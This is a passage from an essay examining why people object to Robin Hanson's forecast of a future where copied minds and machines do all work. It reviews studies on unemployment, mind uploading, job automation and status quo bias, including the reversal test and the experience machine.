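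Boredom may also depend on what else people can do. Hetschko and his colleagues cite a 2010 German study in which long-term unemployed people felt sadder than employed people while doing the same things, but spent more of the day on things they enjoyed, so their days were about as pleasant overall. Yet the unemployed reported much lower satisfaction with their lives. In the refugee camp, 78% of the sample showed signs of depression, and the job reduced depression. Rich humans in Hanson's future would have at least as many ways to enjoy themselves as unemployed Germans, so they might have pleasant days and still think poorly of their lives.

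### Standing

Hetschko and his colleagues explain the difference between a pleasant day and a satisfying life by what people expect of someone their age. They write *I* for the satisfaction a person gets from living up to those expectations, and assume that

I(working age, employed) > I(working age, not employed)

I(working age, employed) = I(retirement age, not employed)

People expect healthy adults of working age to have a job, but they don't expect it of retirees. When an unemployed person retires, they still have no work to do and roughly the same income, but they no longer fall short of what others expect. If standing matters, they should become more satisfied. An employed person who retires should stay about as satisfied as before, because they meet expectations both before and after.

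The researchers tested this with a large survey that followed the same Germans from 1984 to 2009. Each year, participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Among 2,115 people who retired from a job, the average hardly changed, from 7.17 to 7.16. Among 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years, the average rose from 6.12 to 6.47 in the first year of retirement. The increase closed about a third of the gap between the two groups. Much of the remaining gap probably existed before the unemployment, since people who later lost their jobs had already been less satisfied while working.

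Retirement might have helped in other ways. The unemployed people's incomes rose by about 6%, their satisfaction with their health rose slightly, and those who had been looking for work could stop. After allowing for all three, the researchers still found that men with no earlier spell of long unemployment gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from a job. For women, the difference was only 0.03. In a summary of their further checks, Hetschko and colleagues report that the gain was larger for people who had retirement imposed on them, so it probably didn't occur just because people retired when they expected to enjoy it. They kept the same explanation in the version they published in 2014.

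They go further in the 2011 version and call the failure to meet expectations "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment, because satisfaction recovers when unemployed people retire, even though their routine and social contacts don't change. That seems too strong. Routine and contacts might matter less to people in their sixties than to those in their thirties, and stopping the search for work may bring relief that a yes-or-no question about job-hunting doesn't fully capture.

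Standing also mattered in the refugee camps, but mostly within the family. The researchers asked people to rank themselves on a scale where 10 was the person who brings the greatest value to their family. Men ranked themselves higher when they had a job and lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The job had much less effect on where people placed themselves in the wider community, and that effect largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for family rank.

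In both countries, men gained more than women from having a job or from no longer being expected to have one. That fits a norm that men should be breadwinners. A universal need to be useful could also explain the difference in the camps, where women spent a lot of time with children, so perhaps they were already useful and had less to gain.

### Being of use

The question about family rank doesn't separate being respected from being useful, because someone who brings value to a family is probably both. Other results from the refugee study suggest that something about doing the work mattered, beyond just having the job. People's well-being was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each extra day since they had last worked, even though they were still employed.

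The researchers also told all the workers that aid organisations would use the information to help provide services, so the experiment can't show how much believing the work was useful mattered. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same job for the same pay, then telling one group that an organisation will use their sheets and the other that it will throw them away. A benefit only in the first group would suggest that people need to be of use, while an equal benefit in both would be better explained by activity or having a job.

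The German results suggest that people can do without a useful job, at least late in life. Those who retired from work were on average as satisfied as before, though 31% became more satisfied and 31% became less satisfied. Many of them may still have been useful to their families. Retirees with children under 14 in the household gained more satisfaction than others, perhaps because they liked having someone to look after, or just because they enjoyed the extra time with the children. Only about 3% of the retirees lived with children that young, so this is weak evidence.

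Hussam and her colleagues cite a finding that is more favorable to Bostrom's idea of artificial purpose. In a 2021 study, 94% of workers whose jobs sociologists had considered useless or alienating said their work was meaningful. People may be able to find meaning in almost any task, but these workers could believe that somebody wanted the job done, if only because somebody was paying for it. A person who takes on a challenge an AI has invented to keep them busy knows that nobody else needs the result.

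### Living among people who still work

The people in all these studies lived in societies where others still worked, so the studies can't show what happens when nobody is needed. The Swedish winners had neighbours with jobs, and the German retirees lived on pensions in an economy full of workers. Those who retired early because of unemployment needed at least fifteen years of pension insurance to qualify, so nearly all of them had worked for a long time.

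This matters most for social standing, which depends on comparison with others. Hetschko and his colleagues cite studies from Britain, Australia, South Africa and Germany in which the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people was smaller where unemployment was higher. Another study found a smaller gap in regions where voters seemed to have a weaker work ethic. If this pattern held even when everyone was unemployed, unemployment would carry no shame. But the gap can also narrow because people with jobs feel worse, perhaps from fear of losing them. And Keynes thought the desire to feel superior might be insatiable, so people who could no longer compete through work might compete in other ways.

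Marienthal and the refugee camps come closest to a world where nobody works, and neither is very reassuring. People in Marienthal became resigned even though most of their neighbours were also out of work. In the camps, only 11% of the sample had worked in the previous month, yet men's opinion of their place in the family fell when they received money without a job. It is hard to know how much to conclude from this. The villagers were poor and used to factory hours. Most of the refugees had fled Myanmar about two years earlier, bringing the belief that a man should earn his family's living. Someone born into a world without jobs might never acquire that belief.

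If people need to be of use, a world where nobody works could be worse for them than unemployment is now. An unemployed person today can still repair a neighbour's roof or look after a sick parent, and the neighbour or parent may have nobody else to ask. In a world of deep redundancy, the neighbour or parent could always ask a machine. The refugees' job would also be hard to offer in that world, because an aid organisation would have better ways of finding out how people spend their time. It could still hire people to help their mental health, but it couldn't honestly tell them that it needed the information.

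These explanations lead to opposite predictions about Hanson's future. If people without work suffer mainly from low standing, they should suffer less when no one else works either, but if they suffer mainly from being no use to anyone, they should suffer more. Hanson's listeners know only a world in which most adults are expected to work, so when they imagine being idle in the future, they may be imagining how unemployment feels today.

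## What surveys and experiments find that people object to

When Hanson describes a future without work, his listeners may be imagining today's unemployment. Careful questioning should reveal whether they are. Hanson's own reports can't settle this, but psychologists and pollsters have asked larger groups about future societies, moving a mind into a computer, and machines taking over jobs. Most asked about one part of such a future at a time, so each of their studies bears on only part of the reaction.

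### Imagined societies

In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) asked 595 people across eight studies to imagine society in 2050 after a particular change. In the first study, the world had mitigated climate change. In the second and third, governments had relaxed abortion laws or legalised marijuana, and in the other five, a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in its problems, its progress, and its people's character and values. They also answered questions about the present, such as whether they would act on climate change or vote for a Muslim politician.

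People who expected a change to make others warmer and more moral tended to support it, whatever the change was. No other kind of prediction correlated consistently with people's present attitudes.

Hanson quotes some details of this result in Overcoming Bias' *What About The Future Matters?*. People were somewhat more likely to support a change if they expected it to reduce crime, poverty and disease, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for expected warmth and morality. Expected progress in areas like science and education was related to support in only one study, and expectations about freedom, pleasure and wealth hardly mattered. Hanson concluded that people "hardly care at all" about poverty or freedom in the distant future, and care mostly about whether future people will be nice. He took this as a sign of far mode, and argued that people use their opinions about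 the distant future mainly to show their associates that they support good behaviour. He called the result "pretty sad", since future people will care about much more than their own kindness.

His conclusion goes further than the evidence. A prediction can be linked to support only if people disagree about it. If nearly everyone thinks that legalising marijuana wouldn't affect poverty, their answers about poverty can't predict whether they support legalisation, however much they care about the poor. People who expect less crime probably also expect more honest neighbours, so the statistics can't show whether people want less crime because it would mean kinder neighbours, or want kinder neighbours partly because there would be less crime.

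The studies were also small, averaging about 74 people each. A study of that size would miss a correlation of 0.2 more often than it would detect it, so a single study's failure to find a link is weak evidence that there is none, although the pooled results are harder to dismiss. Hanson also pointed out that the studies covered few kinds of change, and he was dissatisfied with the statistics.

The biggest problem with applying the result to Hanson's forecast is that none of these futures involved automation. All were societies of ordinary humans, and the changes gave participants no reason to think that human work would lose its value. An em economy could change who is poor and who holds power far more than a new marijuana law would, and people might then care a great deal about both.

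If the finding carries over, it fits Alexander's fear that competition would remove what people value, because workers who can think only about work have lost much of what makes people warm. Describing the ems' friendships should then also win more support than describing their wages. One of Hanson's readers wondered whether people would see the enthusiasts for transforming humanity or their opponents as the warmer side. It isn't obvious whether people would see ems as warm either, since Hanson expects them to keep most human desires but also to end many copies after a few hours' work.

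Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, collected visions of utopia from existing writings to see how widely each one appealed. He recounts in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that he polled people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. He had first looked for social scientists who studied which utopias attract which sorts of people, but the only relevant field he found was Utopian Studies.

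Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound bad for reasons that have little to do with what living in them would be like, and he lists three in *Visualizing Utopia*. Utopias sound dull because they contain no conflict or challenge. They sound homogeneous, and even totalitarian, because it is hard to describe many people who all live differently. And they sound alien because many people are uncomfortable with anything too unlike the present.

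Only the last of these is strangeness. A forecast that all humans will be rich and retired also sounds dull, and it describes billions of lives in one phrase. So Hanson could be right that people dislike most futures described in detail, but wrong about why. Karnofsky's poll was informal, and its results would have depended partly on how well each passage was written. But unlike Hanson's anecdotes, it included a set of futures that their inventors thought people would like.

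### Moving a mind into a computer

The workers in Hanson's forecast are copied minds, so some of the hostility might be to the copying. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) ran four studies with 952 people to learn who condemns mind uploading. Participants read a story in which a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one and copy what each cell does onto a computer. When the machines finish, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

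| Study | Participants | What differed between versions of the story | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 Americans, online | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Study 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | The mind moved to a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain | None detected |
| Study 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | His heart stopped or kept beating, and the story did or didn't describe his feelings afterwards | None detected |
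| Study 3 | 303 people, mostly students, reached through Finnish student associations | Nothing | Not applicable |

In all four studies, people who valued moral purity were more likely to condemn the scientist, while fans of science fiction were more approving. People who value purity treat some acts as degrading even when they harm nobody, and tend to agree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". In the last two studies, people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, such as overhearing strangers having sex, were more disapproving. Religious people condemned the scientist more in the American sample, but in Finland this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for moral values.

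These links are real but weak. In the student study, each extra point on the seven-point purity scale was associated with 0.14 points less approval, and each extra point of interest in science fiction with 0.21 points more. Purity, sexual disgust and science fiction together explained only about 9% of the differences in approval.

Science fiction fans might approve because uploading no longer seems strange to them, as Hanson would expect. But people who already like strange ideas may read more science fiction. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some people to read stories about uploading before giving their opinion. The one experiment that varied something like strangeness found no difference between waking up as a chimpanzee and waking up in a computer. About 40 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

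In Study 2, people who feared death more were more approving of uploading, perhaps because they saw it as a way to live longer, though this link was no longer clear after the researchers accounted for disgust. The researchers also report that people who condemn suicide accept uploading more readily. Their scoring seems to imply the opposite, because they describe a high score as greater approval of suicide, and people with higher scores were more approving of uploading.

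A follow-up in 2021 linked approval of the scientist to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and to Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) summarises that result and adds a survey of 1,007 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.58 among people who thought death is the end, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife.

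The same survey asked people whether their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things. The more they felt that they mattered, the less they approved of uploading, with a correlation of −0.19. People who feel significant could have more to lose in a world where software can hold any mind, and their concern might resemble the objection that nobody would need humans in Hanson's future. But the questions were about having a life that matters "even considering how big the universe is", and people can feel that their lives matter in that sense without anyone needing them. People who are content with their lives may also have less use for a second one. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. They also took the data from the project behind the 2021 work, so the two follow-ups don't confirm each other independently.

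The averages may be more informative than the correlations. The 2023 figures, weighted by group size, average about 4.2, slightly on the approving side of the midpoint. When Laakasuo and colleagues asked people how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, the average answer was below 3 out of 7. The 2023 respondents were unusually secular, with about two thirds calling themselves atheists or agnostics. Still, if most people were horrified by the idea of a mind in a computer, we would see much lower approval and much more disgust.

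So disgust at uploading probably accounts for only a small part of the reaction Hanson describes. The story in the 2023 study leaves out nearly everything else in Hanson's forecast. The scientist chooses to upload himself, and nobody loses a job. There is also only ever one of him, because his body dies in the story so that readers won't picture two copies of the same mind, whereas Hanson's economy runs on thousands of copies of one person. People who accept the scientist's decision might feel quite differently about a company that copies him each morning and deletes the copies at night.

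### Losing a job to a machine

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that when other workers are going to lose their jobs, people tend to prefer that humans replace them rather than robots, but they tend to prefer a robot when they consider losing their own job.

Granulo and colleagues trace the reversal to self-worth. People find losing a job to a machine or a program less threatening to their sense of themselves than losing it to another person. If a colleague takes your job, your employer has compared the two of you and chosen your colleague, while few people feel humiliated that a calculator adds faster than they do. But people also see a robot as a greater threat to their economic future, which makes sense if the machine that took this job could take the next one too.

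A preference for the familiar doesn't easily explain this on its own, since people should then want a human replacement in both cases. Two other explanations fit the results better. Worry about one's economic future is an ordinary fear of losing income, and the threat to self-worth resembles the loss of standing that Hetschko and colleagues found among unemployed Germans. This resemblance also suggests that losing work would be less humiliating if machines took everyone's job.

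Hanson's listeners are mostly judging what happens to strangers a century from now, much as they would judge the loss of someone else's job. They may therefore prefer human workers more strongly than they would if they imagined being replaced themselves. People could also react differently to ems than to robots, because most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. A person who lost a job to one might feel outdone by a better person and still expect the copies to follow them into every other occupation. This is only a guess, since Granulo and colleagues studied robots and software. They also asked people to compare two ways of losing work, so someone who preferred being replaced by a robot may still have hated both options.

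A larger American survey asked which jobs machines ought to do. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School questioned 2,357 adults about 940 occupations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Their abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), reports a sample matched to the census and 23,570 ratings, which works out to ten per person and about 25 per occupation. People rated each occupation twice, first for AI as it was in 2025 and then for an AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a human.

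Friis and Riley wanted to separate doubts about AI's performance, which should fade as it improves, from objections of principle that should remain. To measure the objections of principle, they made a scale of moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever its benefits.

People supported letting machines replace workers in 30% of occupations (about 280), and in 58% (about 545) when they imagined better machines. They were already willing to let machines replace cashiers and conveyor operators before the machines were good enough. They rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists however well the AI performed. Friis and Riley expect the most friction in jobs such as school psychologist and fraud examiner, where AI may become capable while people still find its use repugnant.

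Better AI performance removed much of the resistance to automating jobs, but 42% of occupations (395) still lacked support even when people imagined a machine that was both better and cheaper. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) is therefore about half right when it summarises the research as showing that resistance comes from doubts about feasibility, not from ethical objections about devaluing human labour. Friis and Riley describe the occupations that are off limits on principle as a small group, so repugnance probably can't account for all 395. Some people may have been thinking about what would happen to the workers.

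The survey is evidence against the idea that people have a general horror of machines in human roles, since most participants responded to practical information about quality and cost. It is much weaker evidence about how people would view a world in which machines do everything, because participants judged one occupation at a time. Someone who accepts a machine at the checkout may assume that the cashier will find other work. That assumption is reasonable for cashiers, drivers or clerks taken separately, but it fails if machines do all of these jobs at once. Participants' approval of automating 58% of occupations, judged one by one, therefore doesn't show that they would approve of automating all of those occupations together.

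The objections of principle are also relevant to Restrepo's argument that enough computing power can make up for any lack of a "human touch". People who objected on principle rejected a machine therapist after being told to imagine that it outperformed the human. But they didn't have to pay more for a human in the survey, and some might choose differently if the human charged $150 an hour and the machine $2.

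### A world without paid work

In the poll closest to Hanson's subject, Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans what they would want in a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work (Ramamurti, *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*). Sixty-seven percent of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), which dates the results to December 2025.

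This looks like strong support for the view that people need to be needed, but it is a little hard to interpret because a single figure covers both purpose and dignity. A job might give someone purpose because others depend on the work, and dignity because neighbours respect anyone who has a job. The figure can't show which of the two people had in mind. People can also believe that others need jobs without thinking that they need one themselves.

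The poll also asked who should own the robots and AI systems. Ramamurti reads the answers as a wish to share the gains broadly and equally, and jokes that Americans have "a bit of a socialist streak" when it comes to AI. So at least some respondents seem to care about ownership as well as purpose, but their answers don't show how much of their unease about such a world would remain if they got the ownership they wanted.

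People's views about work in general may also differ from what they would do about their own job. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Julian Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He asked those with jobs what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to quit voluntarily, if they kept benefits such as healthcare and a pension. The offers rose from 60% to 120% of salary in steps of ten percentage points.

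| Guaranteed income, as a share of salary | Workers who would quit |
|---|---|
| 80% | Slightly more than half |
| 90% | About 65% |
| 100% | About 75% |
| 120% | 80% |

So more than half of the workers would accept a 20% pay cut to be free of their job. Only one in five refused even the highest offer. The share who refused was 16% in Britain, 18% in the United States and Denmark, and 29% in India, where the online sample was mostly graduates and office workers.

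Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs. A third put purpose, learning or contributing to society first, and about a quarter put pay and benefits first. The rest valued the company of others or social status. Among those who put purpose first, 23% refused every offer, compared with 14% of those who put pay first. This difference is consistent with a need to be needed, but most of those who put purpose first would still leave.

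The sorting is somewhat arbitrary. About a third of the workers Jacobs classified gave their top score to more than one motive, and he assigned each of them to whichever of those motives had the fewest top scores overall. Pay got the most top scores, so the rule tends to move people out of the group that works for money. Jacobs reports that his main comparisons are much the same without this rule, but his estimate that nearly three quarters of workers have mainly non-monetary motives depends partly on it.

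Two thirds of Americans think that people need jobs, yet most workers would give theirs up for a guaranteed income. This is partly because leaving a job is different from giving up work. Jacobs asked people how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income. Of those who valued status most, 55% would start a business or look for other paid work. Of those who valued purpose most, 57% would volunteer or care for someone. Those who worked for the money were the only group in which a large majority, 79%, chose leisure or travel.

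These plans assume that someone still wants the new business, the volunteer or the carer, which may not be true in Hanson's future. Jacobs therefore measured how attached people are to their current jobs in an economy that offers many other ways to be useful. Someone could accept 80% of their salary to give up an office job and still dread a world in which nobody has any use for them.

His offers also let workers decide whether to stop working. Chan and colleagues, who reviewed research on unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and others, found that people without work generally fare well if they chose to stop and badly if they didn't. In Hanson's scenario, humans have no choice about retiring. An audience could dislike being forced to retire even if most of them would happily choose to retire on the same terms. None of the attitude surveys compares a future where stopping work is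 optional with one where it is compulsory.

Jacobs also found that people who thought AI was likely to take their job asked for less money to leave it. The drop was steeper among those who valued purpose or companionship than among those who valued pay. They may have become less attached to work they expected to lose, but Jacobs warns that gloomy people might simply be more likely both to expect automation and to settle for less. In Britain, workers who valued something other than pay also became more convinced that the political system is "rigged" as they grew more worried about AI in their industry, and money alone would probably not remove that resentment.

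### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published experiment appears to describe a future in detail and vary wages, ownership, power and strangeness separately. Without one, it is hard to tell which part of Hanson's forecast people object to when they reject it.

Such an experiment would not be especially difficult to run. Researchers could write a two-page account of life in 2150 and change five features of it independently:

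- **Wages:** human work pays enough to live on, or almost nothing.
- **Ownership:** everyone has a secure share of the machines, or a few people own them all.
- **Power:** human voters can replace the government and change its rules, or their votes have no effect.
- **Importance:** what people do still shapes how things turn out, or little would change if they stopped.
- **Strangeness:** ordinary-looking machines do the work in familiar towns, or copied minds do it in cities too fast for a human to follow.

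Five features with two settings each make 2⁵ = 32 versions. Each participant would read one randomly chosen version and rate it from 0 to 10. The first four features match the four losses lumped together as "irrelevance". Most combinations can be made believable, though some sound odd. For example, a government might pay people for work that nobody uses, so they keep their wages but lose their importance. Parents might earn nothing for raising their children but still be important because the children depend on them.

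To see why the features must vary separately, suppose that the average ratings came out in one of two ways:

| Human work | Human wealth | Ratings if people mainly fear poverty | Ratings if people mainly want to earn their living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a living wage | Secure | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Pays a living wage | Almost none | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Pays almost nothing | Secure | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Pays almost nothing | Almost none | 2.0 | 3.0 |

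These numbers are invented. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would show a large fall in both cases, of 5 points or 4, so the third row is needed to distinguish them. If people mainly fear poverty, losing wages lowers the score by 0.5 points when wealth is secure and 4 points when it isn't. If they want to earn their living, it lowers the score by 3 points either way. The importance feature would then show whether they care about the earning itself or about being of use.

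The sample would need to be fairly large. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,600 participants, 800 would read each setting of every feature, and the margin of error on the average effect of losing wages would be about 0.2 points. Testing whether secure wealth cancels that effect requires comparing four groups of 400, which doubles the margin to 0.4. That is precise enough to distinguish the two patterns in the table, but detecting a subtler difference could take several thousand people.

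Participants would also have to believe the story's claims about property. It might help to write the story as a history in which nobody has taken anything from humans by 2150, so that their security is a fact of the story rather than a promise.

A few additions would test the other claims about Hanson's audiences. One extra group could read an equally detailed account of a pleasant future in which people keep their jobs. A low rating would suggest that people dislike detailed futures in general. Of the participants who read about copied minds, half could read that these minds have friends and spare time, and half that they think only about work. If Alexander's worry or Bain's finding about warmth applies to ems, the first half should give higher ratings, at least among participants who think that ems have feelings. To test Caplan's complaint about wording, some people could read that humans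 are "sidelined" and others that they have retired. Hanson thinks people might come to approve of strange futures given time, so the researchers could ask everyone for a second rating a month later.

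## Whether rejection reflects attachment to the present

Status quo bias means preferring a state of affairs only because it is the present one. Everyone who hears Hanson's forecast today lives in an economy that runs on human work, so the bias could affect nearly all of them, including those who hate their jobs. If people came to rate a strange future higher after a month, they had probably rated it lower at first partly because it wasn't the present.

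Status quo bias can be strong even when little is at stake. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and under 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and under 6% wanted the reliable service. Some customers may have grown used to outages, but that is unlikely to explain why both groups' preferences matched their existing service so closely.

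### The reversal test

To detect this bias, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose asking people who think it would be bad to increase something whether it would be good to decrease it. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad must believe that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it, and should explain why. Most things that come in degrees have many possible levels and only a few best ones, so it would be a coincidence if we were already at one of those.

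The main example in Bostrom and Ord's "The Reversal Test" is a safe treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. Some critics think the treatment would make society worse, but hardly any of them would welcome one that made everyone slightly less intelligent.

People can sometimes answer the challenge. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would mean replacing clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit, so it makes sense to leave height alone. The challenge doesn't apply to people who would prefer a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, opposes letting parents choose their children's genes, and he seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

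Pensions, sick pay and child benefits have made people's survival less dependent on their own work. Someone who objects to machines reducing this dependence further should say whether it would be better to increase it, for example by abolishing pensions so that old people had to work or go hungry. Few people would say yes. The rest need to explain why today's level of dependence is best, even though it differs between countries. A Dane who loses a job, for example, is in much less danger than an Indian labourer who does.

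Bostrom and Ord discuss several explanations that someone might offer:

- **Evolution.** Natural selection has probably given the human heart about the right size for the body. Keynes thought that it had also fitted people for the struggle to survive. But human instincts evolved long before wages or pensions, so they can't explain why the present mixture of the two is ideal. Selection also favours reproduction, and a life that produces many children may not be a good one.
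- **Transition costs.** The United States might be right to keep its feet and pounds even if the metric system is better, because switching is expensive. Someone who has trained for twenty years as a surgeon would lose a great deal if surgery became worthless. But this cost falls mostly on people who are working when the change comes. It is a good reason to protect them, and a poor reason to want people born a century later to need jobs.
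- **Risk.** Uncertainty alone doesn't favour the present, because a change could also turn out better than anyone expects. Bostrom and Ord imagine our apelike ancestors debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, with no way of foreseeing literature or music. An objector has to show that the likely losses outweigh the likely gains. Drago and Laine try to do so when they argue that people would lose their bargaining power along with their jobs, and might never get it back.
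- **Person-affecting ethics.** On this view, we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, and we have no general reason to create extra happy people. It would undermine the claim that trillions of happy ems make Hanson's future better. It doesn't explain why the humans in that future should have to earn their living.

Bostrom and Ord apply the same test to objections about fairness. If the objection is that only the rich could afford to become more intelligent, they would ask whether it would be better for the rich to suffer slight brain damage. They allow one exception, for a person whose welfare is average, because either raising or lowering that person's welfare would make society less equal. This exception could justify objecting to machines that free only some people from work, but not to a future in which everyone retires equally rich.

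### Less work and no work

The test works best for small changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote. This matters a lot for Hanson's forecast, in which the need for human work falls nearly to zero, because someone can oppose such a large drop without thinking the present level is best.

To see how, let *d* be the share of a person's living that depends on their own work. Suppose that depending on work gives people a sense of purpose, but that the danger of losing everything grows faster as *d* rises. The value of each level might then be

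V(d) = 6d − 5d²

| Share of living that depends on work | Value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 80% (the present, by assumption) | 1.6 |
| 60% | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.6 |
| 0% | 0 |

The numbers are invented. A person with these values thinks that people depend on work too much now, and would welcome any cut that left the share above 40%. They would still rate a world without that dependence as the worst in the table. They pass the reversal test easily, much as Sandel does, and might be delighted with Keynes's fifteen-hour week. The workers in Jacobs's survey who would give up their jobs for 80% of their salary could also hold this view.

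The same example also supports the other side, because someone who thinks the ideal amount of work is zero would welcome small cuts too. Agreeing that people should work a bit less therefore doesn't settle whether they should stop. Clarke (2016), a philosopher who thinks Bostrom and Ord's test needs modifying, argues that people can meet its burden of proof in a way the two overlooked, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they believed.

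### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's second test accounts for transition costs and risk. They imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors offset the damage with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence, so people end up as clever as before. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than ever. It would be absurd to put the poison back, so it seems that becoming more intelligent would have been good in the first place.

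In a similar story about work, a crop disease doubles the labour needed to grow food. Engineers build machines to do the extra work, so people's hours stay the same. When the disease dies out, the machines remain, and farmers could feed everyone in half the time. Hardly anyone would want to bring the disease back or smash the machines to keep farmers busy. Someone who objects in advance to machines that halve farm work should therefore wonder whether they are only attached to the present number of hours.

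Bostrom and Ord also imagine repeating the poisoning many times, and ask at which point anyone would want to keep the poison. It is hard to name such a point for intelligence, but someone who wants to be needed could name one for work. They could choose the last round, when the disease is the only reason left for anyone to rely on anyone else. It would still be awkward to want to preserve a disease so that people feel needed. The story also assumes that everybody benefits from the spare machines. If one landowner held them all, the farmers might have good reason to wish the disease had stayed.

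### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel. Hanson's audiences seem to refuse something similar when they complain about a future in which they would be rich but their actions would hardly matter.

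Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were clinging to the lives they already had. He told students that they had been living in such a machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported these results:

| What students heard about their real life | Share who chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
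| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people mainly valued reality, most of them should have chosen to leave the machine for Monaco. But each group had only about 24 students, and De Brigard's story doesn't remove status quo bias. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the story makes the machine the status quo, so the bias now favours staying in it.

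In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers tried to eliminate status quo bias. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's story, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Another 82 students advised a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all of his best experiences there. About 55% of these students thought he should choose the machine.

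Weijers changed several things at once, so status quo bias may not explain the whole shift. In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) divided the difference of about 40 percentage points into three parts. Removing distractions from Nozick's story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting the stranger's past equally between the two lives for another 12. Choosing for a stranger probably also weakens attachment to one's own life, so status quo bias might explain between 12 and 24 points.

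Rowland suspected that Boris's supporters just wanted him to have more fun. He rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people then chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this study badly flawed because people couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism is fair, but Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. People who had no preference should also have split about evenly between the two lives. So most people seem to value reality even when neither life is the present one, though many will trade it for enough pleasure.

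Reluctance to leave one's present life may also be reasonable. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people in these stories want to keep particular things, such as their friends and their home. Weijers tested this by asking people about an imagined machine that simulates the people they know. When only the participant was offered a machine, 42% of 140 people said they should accept. When the participant's family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and could no longer be reached, 68% of 101 people said so. Many people apparently wanted to stay in reality mainly because the people they loved were there. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks status quo bias and a dislike of risk influence these choices.

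Weijers also asked people for their reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Hanson's listeners could easily likewise ignore his statement that humans would be rich.

A parallel to De Brigard's question would ask people to imagine that they grew up in a rich world where machines do all the work, and that someone now proposes switching off most of the machines so that people have to earn their food. That proposal would probably lose a vote. But this version makes the automated world the present one, so attachment to the present could explain the result. A fairer question would ask about a stranger who has spent half his life in each world. If the answers resembled those Weijers got, some of the opposition to Hanson's future would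 disappear, but plenty would remain.

### Foragers and farmers

One could base a historical version of the same charge on Hanson's forecast. In a passage that Alexander quotes on Slate Star Codex, Hanson suggests that em lives may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers' lives, or farmers' from foragers'. He grants that readers who would fight to prevent the em era may be true to their core values, but he advises them to first try to see em life as a typical em would.

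According to the argument from ancestors, our horror at the next era may be weak evidence that it would be bad, because earlier people would probably have rejected changes that most of us are glad they couldn't stop. Foragers would probably have refused a life of digging the same field every year and handing part of the harvest to a lord. Farmers would probably have been appalled by modern cities, where people have few children and many don't go to church.

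This argument works only if the ancestors were mistaken. By Hanson's account, almost everyone lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, so a forager who foresaw famine and serfdom might have been right about the next several thousand years of farming. Our being glad of how things turned out isn't good evidence that the forager was wrong because, as Carlsmith said about the Greeks, nearly any creature will be glad of whatever process produced it. If we discount the foragers' horror because it came from their own values, we should be equally suspicious of our approval of industrial life.

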